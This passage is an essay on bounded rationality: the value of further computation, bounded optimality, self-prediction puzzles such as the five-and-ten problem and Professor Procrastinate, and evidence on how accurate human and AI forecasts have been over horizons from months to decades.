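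This approach is open to objection because it treats the answer to a calculation as a matter of chance even though logic already determines it. But it lets an agent ask what a calculation is worth before doing it.

But thinking always takes time and effort. In 1971 Good distinguished type 1 rationality, which means maximising expected utility without regard to the time and effort needed to work out how, from type 2, which takes them into account. Type 1 rationality requires the person in Savage's example to know the remote digit of pi she is betting on, while type 2 allows her to guess.

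The value of a computation is then

expected value of the best option after it − value of the best option now − its cost

Suppose option A is worth 10 and option B is estimated at 9. One more calculation will show that B is really worth either 5 or 13, with equal probability. If it turns out to be 5, the agent takes A and gets 10. If it turns out to be 13, she takes B. The expected result of calculating first is

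0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 13 = 11.5

Without the calculation she would take A and get 10, so the calculation is worth doing if it reduces her payoff by less than 1.5. If B could only be worth between 8.5 and 9.5, she would take A in any case, and the calculation would be worth nothing even though it would make her estimate of B more accurate.

The formula also helps an agent decide what to think about. If a different calculation would show that A is worth either 8 or 12, she would switch to B and get 9 if A turned out to be worth 8, so the expected result is 10.5. If both calculations take the same time, she should examine B first, because its value is more uncertain.

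Distant consequences are worth calculating only if they could change the choice. Suppose a council values a bridge at 100 and a ferry at 60 over the next fifty years, and later effects could raise or lower either figure by at most 15. The bridge is still better in its worst case, by 85 to 75, so the council doesn't need to work out those effects. If later effects could change either figure by 80, they might be worth years of study.

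### Answers that improve with time

Delay is often the main disadvantage of thinking longer. In his 1987 paper *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, Horvitz considered computer programs that help doctors with diagnosis and treatment. He weighed the value of the best treatment known so far against the losses from computing the answer, including those caused by the wait. More computing is worthwhile as long as it increases the treatment's value by more than it increases these losses.

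Suppose a program recommends better treatments the longer it runs. Each minute of waiting does 5 units of harm to a patient in an emergency and 2 units to a stable patient.

| Minutes of computing | Value of treatment | Net value, emergency | Net value, stable patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 75 | 70 | 73 |
| 2 | 82 | 72 | 78 |
| 3 | 85 | 70 | 79 |
| 4 | 86 | 66 | 78 |

The doctor should act after two minutes in the emergency and after three with the stable patient.

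This works only if the program has a usable answer whenever the doctor stops it. Computer scientists usually measured how long a method took to finish, as though an unfinished answer had no value. Suppose another program finds a treatment worth 88 but takes six minutes and gives no answer before then. In the emergency its net value is 58, which is worse than acting at once. Horvitz therefore wanted methods whose answers improve steadily and approach the best one, although he noted that they usually take longer to finish than methods that give no answer until the end.

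He also criticised satisficing, Simon's rule of taking the first option that is good enough, because it might give up a lot of value when the stakes are high. But his own alternative requires knowing how quickly a program's answers usually improve and how much is lost with each minute of delay. A hospital can learn this from past cases, while someone with a new kind of problem may have no past cases to learn from.

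### One calculation at a time

The true value of a calculation depends on what the agent will calculate next, because a result that doesn't settle the decision now may be useful later. Finding the best sequence of calculations is usually impractical. In 1989, the computer scientists Russell and Wefald proposed valuing each search step as if it were the last before the program had to move (*On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*). Their program takes the step with the highest estimated value first. In Othello, it soundly beat an alpha-beta search program while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same evaluation function, so the advantage came from better choices about what to search.

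The shortcut works well when each further calculation is worth less than the one before. Russell and Wefald themselves showed that it does not always work, and it can make an agent stop too early.

Suppose again that A is worth 10 and B is estimated at 9, but B's value is now the sum of 16 separate effects. Working out each effect will raise or lower the estimate of B by 1, with equal probability. The first calculation can raise the estimate only to 10, which is no better than A, so it is worth nothing on its own, and an agent that uses the shortcut takes A immediately. But working out all 16 effects would raise the expected result from 10 to about 11.2. If each calculation reduced the result by 0.05, the whole analysis would reduce it by 0.8 and still be worthwhile.

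When an action has many small, remote effects, none of them seems worth investigating alone, even if together they could reverse the decision.

### The regress problem

Deciding how long to think also takes thought. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) describes reasoning as an algorithm that selects an action, and metareasoning as an algorithm that operates on that reasoning. Metareasoning is often harder than the original problem. An agent with two options and ten possible calculations can do all ten in about 3.6 million orders, and it could also stop after any calculation. So it might need to decide how long to spend deciding how long to think, and so on without end.

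Thorstad (2022) illustrates this regress in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. At first her options are sums of money. But she could also choose how to work out the sum, such as by consulting a table or building a spreadsheet. She could then choose how to choose between those methods, and each new level seems to improve on the last for the same reason.

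One response is to keep adding levels and prove that they eventually converge, as the economist Barton Lipman did in a 1991 model. Thorstad says such models typically need an uncountable number of levels, and it is hard to believe that a person with limited time faces a problem like that. The philosopher Jon Elster instead proposes stopping at some level and satisficing, which means settling for an action that is good enough. Thorstad objects that Elster assumes what he needs to show, since nothing guarantees that someone who stops deliberating will act well enough. Satisficing also raises further questions, such as how good is good enough and which options to look at first.

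### Judging the program instead of the decision

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) avoid the regress by changing what they evaluate. A perfectly rational agent would choose the best action at every instant, but no agent can do this in a complicated world, because calculation takes time. An agent could instead be guaranteed to find the right action eventually, but a chess program like that might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. An agent could also search for the best sequence of calculations before each decision, but that search takes time too.

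Their own standard, bounded optimality, applies to the agent's whole program. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better in the same environment. Suppose three chess programs run on identical computers with the same time limits. The first thinks for five seconds about every move and scores 50 points in 100 games. The second thinks until its preferred move has stayed the same through three deeper searches, and scores 58. The third spends part of its time estimating how useful each calculation would be, and scores 54. The second is the best of the three. Nobody needs to judge separately whether the third program spent the right amount of time on its estimates, because its score already reflects that time.

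Russell and Subramanian proved that they could construct bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines, and illustrated the method with an automated mail-sorting centre. They also defined a weaker standard for harder cases. Roughly, a program meets this standard if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would match the best program on difficult enough problems.

The designer still has to think to find a good program, but she can do this once, before the program runs, and all its later decisions benefit. The greater difficulty is that the best program depends on which problems it will have to solve. These are easier to predict for a mail-sorting centre, which handles similar letters every day, than for a council that may build only one bridge in a century. Horvitz, who had used the term "bounded optimality" in 1987, warned that it might not be well defined in every situation,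 partly because the best choice could depend on reasoning at an arbitrarily high level.

Thorstad assesses individual decisions, judging the action separately from the deliberation that led to it. An action is rational if it has at least as much expected utility as any other action. A way of deliberating is rational if it has at least as much expected utility as any other way, after accounting for the time and effort it takes. These judgments can differ. Someone booking a hotel decides to take the first room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of her conference, has three stars and includes breakfast. She passes up an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and ends up with a barely adequate one near her price limit. Her way of choosing may have been rational even though booking that room was not.

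On this view the regress does no harm. The person saving for retirement faces several problems, which can be solved separately. She probably faces only the first few, because people can't control their thinking at higher levels. If she could, the best answer to the twelfth problem would probably be to do nothing, since deliberation that far removed from the savings would take a lot of effort and be unreliable. She doesn't need to calculate at the second level either. Thorstad cites the view that people manage their thinking mostly by feelings, such as a sense that an answer is right or that something is wrong with it.

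Thorstad's main argument for separating the levels uses a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. They take longer and are less confident than with similar puzzles that have no tempting wrong answer, so they seem aware of the risk of error. Checking every quick answer would take too much effort, so a good policy for checking will let some mistakes through. If an answer were rational whenever it came from a good policy, 10 cents would be a rational answer, which he finds unacceptable.

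He applies the same reasoning to a mother who is so busy finding money for food and electricity that she gives little thought to a loan, can't repay it and loses her home. It may have been best for her to think mostly about the near future, but borrowing so much was still a mistake. This reasoning describes her situation well, but she couldn't use it to decide when to switch from thinking about the electricity bill to thinking about the loan.

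### Do people think for the right length of time?

In 2022, psychologists at Princeton University and three other institutions reported four experiments on whether people choose their calculations well. Thoughts are hard to observe, so the researchers used mouse clicks in their place. In the first experiment, 95 people moved a cartoon spider three steps through a web, gaining or losing 5 or 10 points at each stop. The values were hidden at first. Participants could click on a stop to reveal its value, starting with those next to the spider and working outwards, but each click took three seconds. They could stop clicking and move at any time.

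The researchers then computed the best possible clicking strategy. The web had only 17 locations, but the revealed values could form more than four billion patterns, and the strategy had to specify whether and where to click next for each one.

People came close to the best strategy. On average they earned 0.92 points per round less than they could have with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than they would have by clicking at random. In 81.5% of clicks they explored a path that looked at least as good as any other, compared with 51.7% for random clicking. They tended to stop when one path was clearly ahead. The value of computation is low at that point, because further clicks are unlikely to change the choice. But they responded less to the size of the lead than the best strategy did.

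People also adapted to different webs. The second experiment, with 298 people, offered four paths of five stops each. In one version, the first four stops on each path gained or lost only one point, while the last was worth 20 or −40. People ignored small early losses and kept clicking to the end of a path. When the large values were at the first stop instead, they checked the start of each path. A strategy that valued every click as if it were the last, like the shortcut for Othello, generally earned less and matched people's behavior poorly. In the version with large values at the end, this strategy places little value on the first click, because that click could reveal a difference of only one point.

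The third experiment let 291 people click on stops in any order. When the largest values were at the end, most people looked there first and worked backwards. When the values were equally large everywhere, 92.4% of their clicks were on a stop that followed one they had already revealed, compared with 75.5% under the best strategy, although this hurt their results only slightly. In the fourth experiment, 93 people planned a road trip by looking up hotel prices, and again mostly searched forwards from the start. In seven of the eight environments across the four experiments, the best strategy predicted people's behaviour better than combinations of simpler rules did.

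These results are better evidence about how people direct their thinking than about how much they think. The researchers couldn't measure how much a three-second wait bothered each participant, so they inferred it from the person's behaviour. Someone who clicked too little would therefore look like someone who disliked the wait. The task was also easier than ordinary planning, because revealed values stayed on the screen and every move had a predictable result.

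These participants looked to the end of the path when the largest values were there, although other research has found that people tend to neglect long-term consequences. The researchers suggest that the participants looked that far ahead because they had practised many times and seen the result of each plan immediately.

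## How can an agent forecast its own later choices?

What an action leads to often depends on what the agent does afterwards. The farmer who rented a poor field for two years did best by planting clover first, because clover would probably make the soil rich for next year's wheat. That calculation assumed that she would definitely plant wheat in the second year. Suppose instead that she will do so only with probability q, and will otherwise leave the field empty. With the same earnings and the same discount factor of 0.9, her options for the first year are worth

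clover: 4 + 0.9 × q × 18

wheat: 10 + 0.9 × q × 10

Here 18 is what wheat earns on average after clover. Clover is now better only if q is above about 0.83, so she has to forecast her own behaviour before she can choose a crop. The Bellman equation omits this problem because it assumes the agent will take the best action in every later state.

### Why an agent can't simulate itself

Suppose a robot will think for an hour and then choose a route. To predict its choice, it could try to simulate the hour. But simulating is part of what the robot does during that hour, so an exact simulation must include a simulated robot that is simulating itself, and so on without end. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act in, similarly notes that a model of an agent in every detail would have to be as big as the agent. A program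 can contain a full copy of its own code, because code can be short, but it can't run that copy to the end before it finishes itself.

An agent can avoid this regress by using a rough model of itself. It still can't predict what it will conclude after learning more, because if it could work that out now, it would already have the conclusion. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone who plans a driving route before visiting a new city and trusts her later self to work out the details.

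It is hard to say what would justify an agent's trust in its later self. In the formal models that Demski and Garrabrant describe, agents are inconsistent if they trust their later selves because they trust whatever their own reasoning proves. Agents that trust their later selves for no reason can put off a task forever, since at every moment they expect to do it later. The positive results so far cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough outcome instead of the best one.

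### An offer that depends on the choice

Unlimited computing power would not solve the problem. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) show this with their simplified adversarial offer, in which an agent chooses between two options. Option 0 pays 1/2. Option 1 pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, picks option 0, and otherwise pays nothing.

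Suppose that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, leaves nothing to chance, and always picks the option that it knows pays more. Its choice follows from its program, so it knows what it will choose:

1. If it will pick option 0, it knows that option 1 pays 1. That is more than 1/2, so it picks option 1.
2. If it will pick option 1, it knows that option 1 pays 0. That is less than 1/2, so it picks option 0.

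Either way, it does the opposite of what it knows it will do. This is a contradiction, so no such agent can exist.

A bounded agent can still learn to handle the offer if it faces the offer many times. In the theory of Oesterheld and colleagues, the agent estimates its reward each time it chooses, and it must meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a simple rule keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent estimates, the agent must have tried the rule and received less than the rule predicted.

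Option 0 always gives a reward of exactly 1/2, so the agent can reject the rule "take option 0 and expect 1/2" only finitely often. After the last rejection, the agent's estimates are at least 1/2, so its rewards must average at least 1/2 too. Option 1 gives no reward whenever the agent takes it, so an agent that took it one time in ten would average only 0.45. The agent must therefore take option 0 almost every time.

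The contradiction disappears because the theory evaluates the agent only by rewards it actually receives. Each time the agent takes option 0, the offer's terms imply that option 1 would have paid 1, but nobody could ever collect that money. But the solution guarantees nothing about an offer the agent faces only once, and it covers only the immediate reward of each choice, so it doesn't help the farmer forecast next year's planting.

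*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) discusses the more general claim that if an agent is free to choose, her choice can't always be predicted, even with full information about her and her situation. For example, someone might always do the opposite of what she is told she will do. Demski and Garrabrant note that a predictor could still be right about her by keeping the prediction secret. An agent that predicts its own choice can't keep the prediction secret from itself, because it is also the one making the choice.

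### The five-and-ten problem

Correct reasoning about one's own actions can also lead to a bad choice. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. In the *Embedded Agency* version, the agent is a simple program that searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

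It seems that the program should find no such proof and take the 10. In fact, if it searches for long enough, it always takes the 5. Let P be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that P is provable. The program will then find the proof and take the 5.
2. It gets $5, so the part of P about taking the 5 is true.
3. It doesn't take the 10. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false, so the part about taking the 10 is true as well.
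4. So if P is provable, P is true. The program can prove this itself by going through the steps above.
5. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, says that any system able to prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.
6. The program therefore finds a proof of P and takes the 5.

Every step in the program's reasoning is valid. The program rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking the money would bring nothing, which is true only because the program never takes the money. More computation doesn't correct the mistake.

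Demski and Garrabrant consider several repairs. The program could look for short proofs first, which works here but can fail in situations that are harder to predict, where the misleading proof may be the shorter one. It could also be slightly uncertain about its own behaviour, but this can also fail. Suppose a robot almost always turns left and believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It will expect turning right to go badly, since a damaged robot does many things badly, and keep turning left for that reason alone.

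Another repair is to have the agent occasionally take each action at random and learn from the results. This often works, but it shows the results of a surprise action, which may differ from the results of a habitual one. If a guard steals once at random, his employer may not have foreseen it and may treat it as a one-off, but an employer who can judge character would never hire a guard whose policy is to steal.

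People choosing between $5 and $10 have no trouble taking the $10. Someone who is sure she will take it may think she would have to be blind to take the $5. That prediction is absurd, but it still leads her to the right choice. Demski and Garrabrant use this problem to show that nobody yet has a satisfactory formal account of how an agent should evaluate an action it knows it won't take. They don't expect intelligent machines to fail at this particular task.

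### Predicting a choice while making it

One way to avoid this problem is to hold, as some philosophers do, that a person deciding what to do should have no credences about which option she will choose. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi are the best-known defenders of this view, which Levi summed up as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

Levi (2007) argues from betting in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. For the walker, carrying an umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it at home is worth 4. Suppose someone offers her a bet that pays 1 if she takes the umbrella. At a price of 0.99, she can buy the bet, take the umbrella and end up with 5.01, more than she can get any other way. The same reasoning works at any price up to 1, because she controls whether she wins. If her credence is the highest price she would pay, she must be certain that she will take the umbrella.

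Levi holds that an act isn't an option for a person who is certain she won't do it. Leaving the umbrella at home would then not be an option for the walker, and the same would be true of every inferior act in every decision, so the advice to choose the best option would never rule anything out. To avoid this result, Levi concludes that the walker should have no credence about which option she will choose, or at least none that she uses to calculate expected utility.

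Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), objects that the argument shows only that the walker is willing to buy the bet together with taking the umbrella, not what she would pay for the bet on its own. He compares her to a driver behind a slow vehicle who is willing to change lanes and accelerate, but who shouldn't be willing to accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Levi replies that someone who controls both actions has no room for such doubts, and that someone who doesn't control them isn't deliberating.

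Rabinowicz accepts that betting can't measure credences about one's current options, because the offer of a bet gives the person a new reason to act, but he concludes that the credences may exist anyway. This seems right. If the walker has good evidence on Monday that she will take her umbrella on Tuesday, it would be odd if she had to discard her estimate on Tuesday morning when the evidence hasn't changed. Such credences can also save time, because a person can avoid examining unattractive options that she is unlikely to choose.

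Alan Hájek goes further in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). The usual formula for the probability of an outcome given an act divides by the probability of the act. If Levi were right, acts would have no probability during rational deliberation, so the formula would fail. Rabinowicz thinks decision theory could avoid this problem by starting from the conditional probabilities. A reply to Hájek, *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), argues that he overlooks the most plausible version of Levi's view and the best argument for it.

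Much of this dispute concerns only the choice a person is making now. Levi allowed her to predict her later choices as she predicts other people's, although Spohn seems to have considered extending the ban to her later choices too. On Levi's view, then, the farmer can have a credence about next year's planting. But he denied that she can choose a whole two-year plan now as if it were a single act, because she can't yet make next year's choice.

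### Professor Procrastinate

An agent that accurately forecasts its own behaviour must still decide how to use the forecast. Holly Smith, then Holly Goldman, introduced the example of Professor Procrastinate in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published a well-known version in 1986. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives a version in which a student asks the professor to review a paper that he will soon present as a job talk. If she agrees and writes the review, he will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, he will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. If she agrees and doesn't write it, he will get no offer. She can write the review, but if she agrees, she will freely keep putting it off.

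Suppose an agent is asked to write a review that she could write but wouldn't, even if she agreed to. Actualists and possibilists disagree about whether this should affect her answer. Actualists say that she should decline, because an agent should compare what would actually happen if she did each act, including what she would go on to do herself. Possibilists say that she should agree, because an agent should do whatever belongs to the best series of acts that she can perform over the rest of her life.

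The main objection to possibilism is that following its advice can lead to the worst outcome. Possibilists say the professor should agree to write the review, however terrible the results would be if she then didn't write it. They reply that she has an unconditional obligation to agree and write it, but a conditional obligation to decline, given that she won't write it.

Critics also point out that a friend who knew the professor well would advise her to decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, replied that the best advice is sometimes false. If a child always does the opposite of what he is told, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we should tell him to turn left. This reply explains how a friend can rightly give the professor false advice, but it doesn't help her decide for herself.

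In Christopher Woodard's non-moral example, Smith would benefit most from buying a plane ticket and flying, but she is afraid of flying and wouldn't board. Possibilism seems to imply that she should buy the ticket even though she would waste her money. Michael Zimmerman accepts this implication on the grounds that boarding is within her control.

Critics usually complain that actualism excuses people too easily. The professor escapes a duty because of her own laziness, while a more reliable colleague in the same position would have to do the work. Actualism can also imply that someone ought to act badly. In another of Smith's examples, a driver behind a truck in a tunnel is about to change lanes illegally, and she will disrupt traffic less if she accelerates as she does so. Under actualism, she ought to accelerate, although she could stay in her lane behind the truck.

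Some philosophers accept part of each view. *Moral Obligations* defends accounts with two kinds of moral "ought", and *Probabilism* proposes a solution for agents whose future choices are still open. An agent that is uncertain about its later behaviour can also calculate expected utility as usual. Suppose a written review is worth 10, declining is worth 6 and an unwritten review is worth 0. The professor should agree if her credence that she will write it is above 0.6. This approach is closer to actualism, since it depends on what she is likely to do and not only on what she could do. It is also more useful for choosing than possibilism, although possibilism may better explain why we would still blame her for declining.

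On another view, securitism, what an agent should do depends on what she can make sure of now. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the professor may be able to take each step when its time comes but unable to do anything today to guarantee the last one. If firmly intending today to write the review would guarantee that she writes it, securitists would tell her to agree.

### Plans instead of predictions

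The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* that people need intentions because their time and knowledge are limited. Unlike a prediction, an intention to do something later settles the matter unless something important changes. Someone who has decided to visit her sister on Friday no longer has to compare everything she might do that day. She only has to work out how to get there, and she can ignore invitations that clash with the visit.

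Plans make an agent's later choices easier to forecast. If the farmer plans to grow wheat, she mainly has to predict whether she will keep to the plan, rather than what she will think best next spring after a year of new information. Plans can also leave out details that the agent will be better able to settle later, such as the driver's route.

But an agent may not follow its plan. Professor Procrastinate may sincerely intend to write the review, but her past behaviour is better evidence of whether she will. If she has written only 3 of the last 10 reviews she promised, agreeing has an expected utility of about 3, and she should decline. If she has written 8 out of 10 when she set aside a day and promised the editor a date, agreeing on those terms has an expected utility of about 8, and she should do so.

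An agent with a plan may keep to it when it no longer makes sense. Constantly reconsidering would avoid this, but it would also remove most of the benefit of planning. Suppose that reconsidering a plan reduces the agent's payoff by 1, and that switching would gain 20 if circumstances have changed. The agent should then reconsider only when the chance of such a change is above 5%. In 1991 the computer scientists David Kinny and Michael Georgeff compared simulated agents that finished each plan before thinking again with agents that often stopped to reconsider. The committed agents did better when their world changed slowly but worse when it changed fast.

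Sometimes a commitment is worth making even though keeping it will predictably leave the agent worse off in some cases. Demski and Garrabrant describe a game in which Alice draws a high or low card, each equally likely, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high one, or 50 cents on average. If she commits to never showing her card, Bob always says 0.5 and she loses 25 cents every time. The commitment halves her average loss, but whenever she draws a low card, she loses 25 cents that she could have saved by showing it.

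Some decision theorists propose that an agent should always do what its earlier self would have committed it to. This rule works for Alice because she can list both cards before the game starts. Demski and Garrabrant object that the rule makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation, and a bounded agent will sometimes face situations it never thought of when it planned.

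## How far ahead have real forecasts held up?

Just as Professor Procrastinate could judge her promises by how many earlier ones she had kept, an agent can judge forecasts of the wider world by how earlier ones turned out. Researchers have scored many forecasts made a few months ahead, far fewer made a few years ahead, and hardly any made decades ahead.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster who says rain is 70% likely isn't necessarily wrong if it stays dry, but you can check her calibration over many forecasts. She is well calibrated if events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

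The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared distance that Joyce's argument for probabilities also used. If f is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

(f − x)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. Exaggerating worsens the expected score. Someone whose credence is 0.7 expects a score of 0.21 if she reports it honestly and 0.25 if she says 0.9.

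A forecaster needs more than good calibration to score well. Suppose she gives 0.8 to ten events, of which seven happen, and 0.2 to ten others, of which one happens. Her average score is 0.16. Someone who gave 0.4 to all twenty would be perfectly calibrated, because eight of them happened, but he would get a worse score of 0.24 because he didn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

A low score can also mean that the questions were easy. If only 12% of the events on a list happen, someone who gives each a probability of 0 scores 0.12, about half the score of someone who always says 0.5. Researchers therefore compare forecasters with simple baselines, such as predicting no change or always stating the base rate.

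### Months ahead

The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, mostly asked about world events one to six months ahead. Its best participants became known as superforecasters. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes an unpublished analysis of how accuracy in the project changed with distance. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly as well as chance, while superforecasters did much better than chance and about as well as they did 125 days ahead. Similarly, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as regular forecasters could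 60 days ahead.

AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters over short periods. The Forecasting Research Institute compares the two on ForecastBench, which combines questions generated from data series, such as economic statistics, with questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model at the time, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions.

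But the superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. The institute acknowledges this and planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems are competing against people who stopped taking part two years ago. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) argues that a system can do well on ForecastBench's market questions largely by staying close to the current market price, because ForecastBench gives forecasters that price and none of the 527 it had tested by August 2026 clearly beat it.

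Direct contests also show a small gap between human and AI forecasters. The Hindustan Times reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, with other AI systems second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 but by only 0.26 in summer 2026, a lead that could easily be chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

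The Metaculus Cup questions all had answers by September, so the forecasts looked at most a few months ahead. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the ForecastBench questions with known answers were also mostly the shortest-range ones. The superforecasters' earliest ForecastBench forecasts were only about two years old in July 2026.

Researchers can try to avoid the wait by giving an AI system only old information and asking it about events that have already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns against relying on such tests because information about the outcomes often leaks into them. For example, a model's training data may include recent text that says which countries acquired nuclear weapons after 1997.

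### One to five years ahead

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is the best-known study at this range. It scored forecasts by 284 experts on questions such as whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years. Most of the long-range forecasts were for three to five years ahead. Specialists did little better than experts from other fields, and had trouble beating forecasts based only on the base rates for changes of leader, policy and economic conditions.

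Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, deny that the book showed experts do no better than chimps throwing darts, though people often cite it as proof of this. But Tetlock wrote in a later book that the experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser checked the published figures and found a smaller decline than this description had led him to expect.

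Forecasters in a later tournament also had difficulty beating simple methods. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics between June and October 2022. Some of the 172 questions concerned risks up to 2100, but only 38 had answers by mid-2025, so the scores cover about three years.

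The institute summarises these scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Individually, however, they failed to beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

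The baselines did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Forecasters often missed fast change. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability, and experts 24.6%, to the results that AI systems achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

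In 2026, the institute reported another underestimate of AI progress in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems. The test's problems change over time, so later sets may be harder, but the forecast for 2026 was far too low.

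### Twenty-five years ahead

The best evidence at longer range comes from a side project of *Expert Political Judgment*. In 1988, Tetlock asked 13 people how likely each of 21 countries and groups was to declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, he asked 34 people similar questions and added 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions secede. The last outcomes were known in 2022. Nuclear status had changed in 12% of the 25-year cases and borders in 23%.

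Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters with two baselines. One always predicted no change. The other always stated the actual rate of change for that period, which nobody could have known in advance. These are the average Brier scores:

| Question | Years ahead | Actual base rate | No change | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
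| Nuclear status | 10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status | 25 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Experts on nuclear proliferation did no better than the baselines at five years but much better at 10 and 25. At 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. The experts therefore weren't simply giving every country a high probability. Experts on borders did no better than non-experts, although both groups beat the baselines.

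The scores get worse with distance partly because the questions get harder. Few borders change in five years, so forecasters can easily score well by predicting that almost none will. Comparing the forecasters with the base-rate baseline at each distance is one way to adjust for this. For borders, their score was about a third lower than the baseline's at five years but only about an eighth lower at 25. For nuclear status, the experts' score was still half the baseline's at 25 years. These fractions are rough because the published scores have only two decimal places.

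*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports another measure of the same forecasts, which is roughly the chance that forecasters gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. On the 25-year nuclear questions, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. The score on the five-year border questions, the easiest of the border set, was 0.86.

These results depend on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers in this period, and Pakistan and North Korea count twice because Tetlock asked about them in both years. India had already exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. They acknowledge that the questions may have been easy, but report that experts still beat non-experts on the three countries that changed. The forecasters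 had only about a minute per country, which makes the experts' success more impressive.

People made one clear mistake in extending their forecasts. A steady 10% risk in every five years adds up to 41% over 25 years:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

Forecasters gave higher probabilities for longer periods, but most of those who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised them by less than this formula implies. The proliferation experts came closest to it. The formula is only a guide, since real risks can rise or fall over time. Still, an agent that raises its probabilities too little for longer periods will underestimate distant risks even if its short-range forecasts are perfect.

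### Why older forecasts are hard to score

Muehlhauser studied past forecasts, which is quicker than waiting 25 years to check new ones, but he concluded that he could learn little from them.

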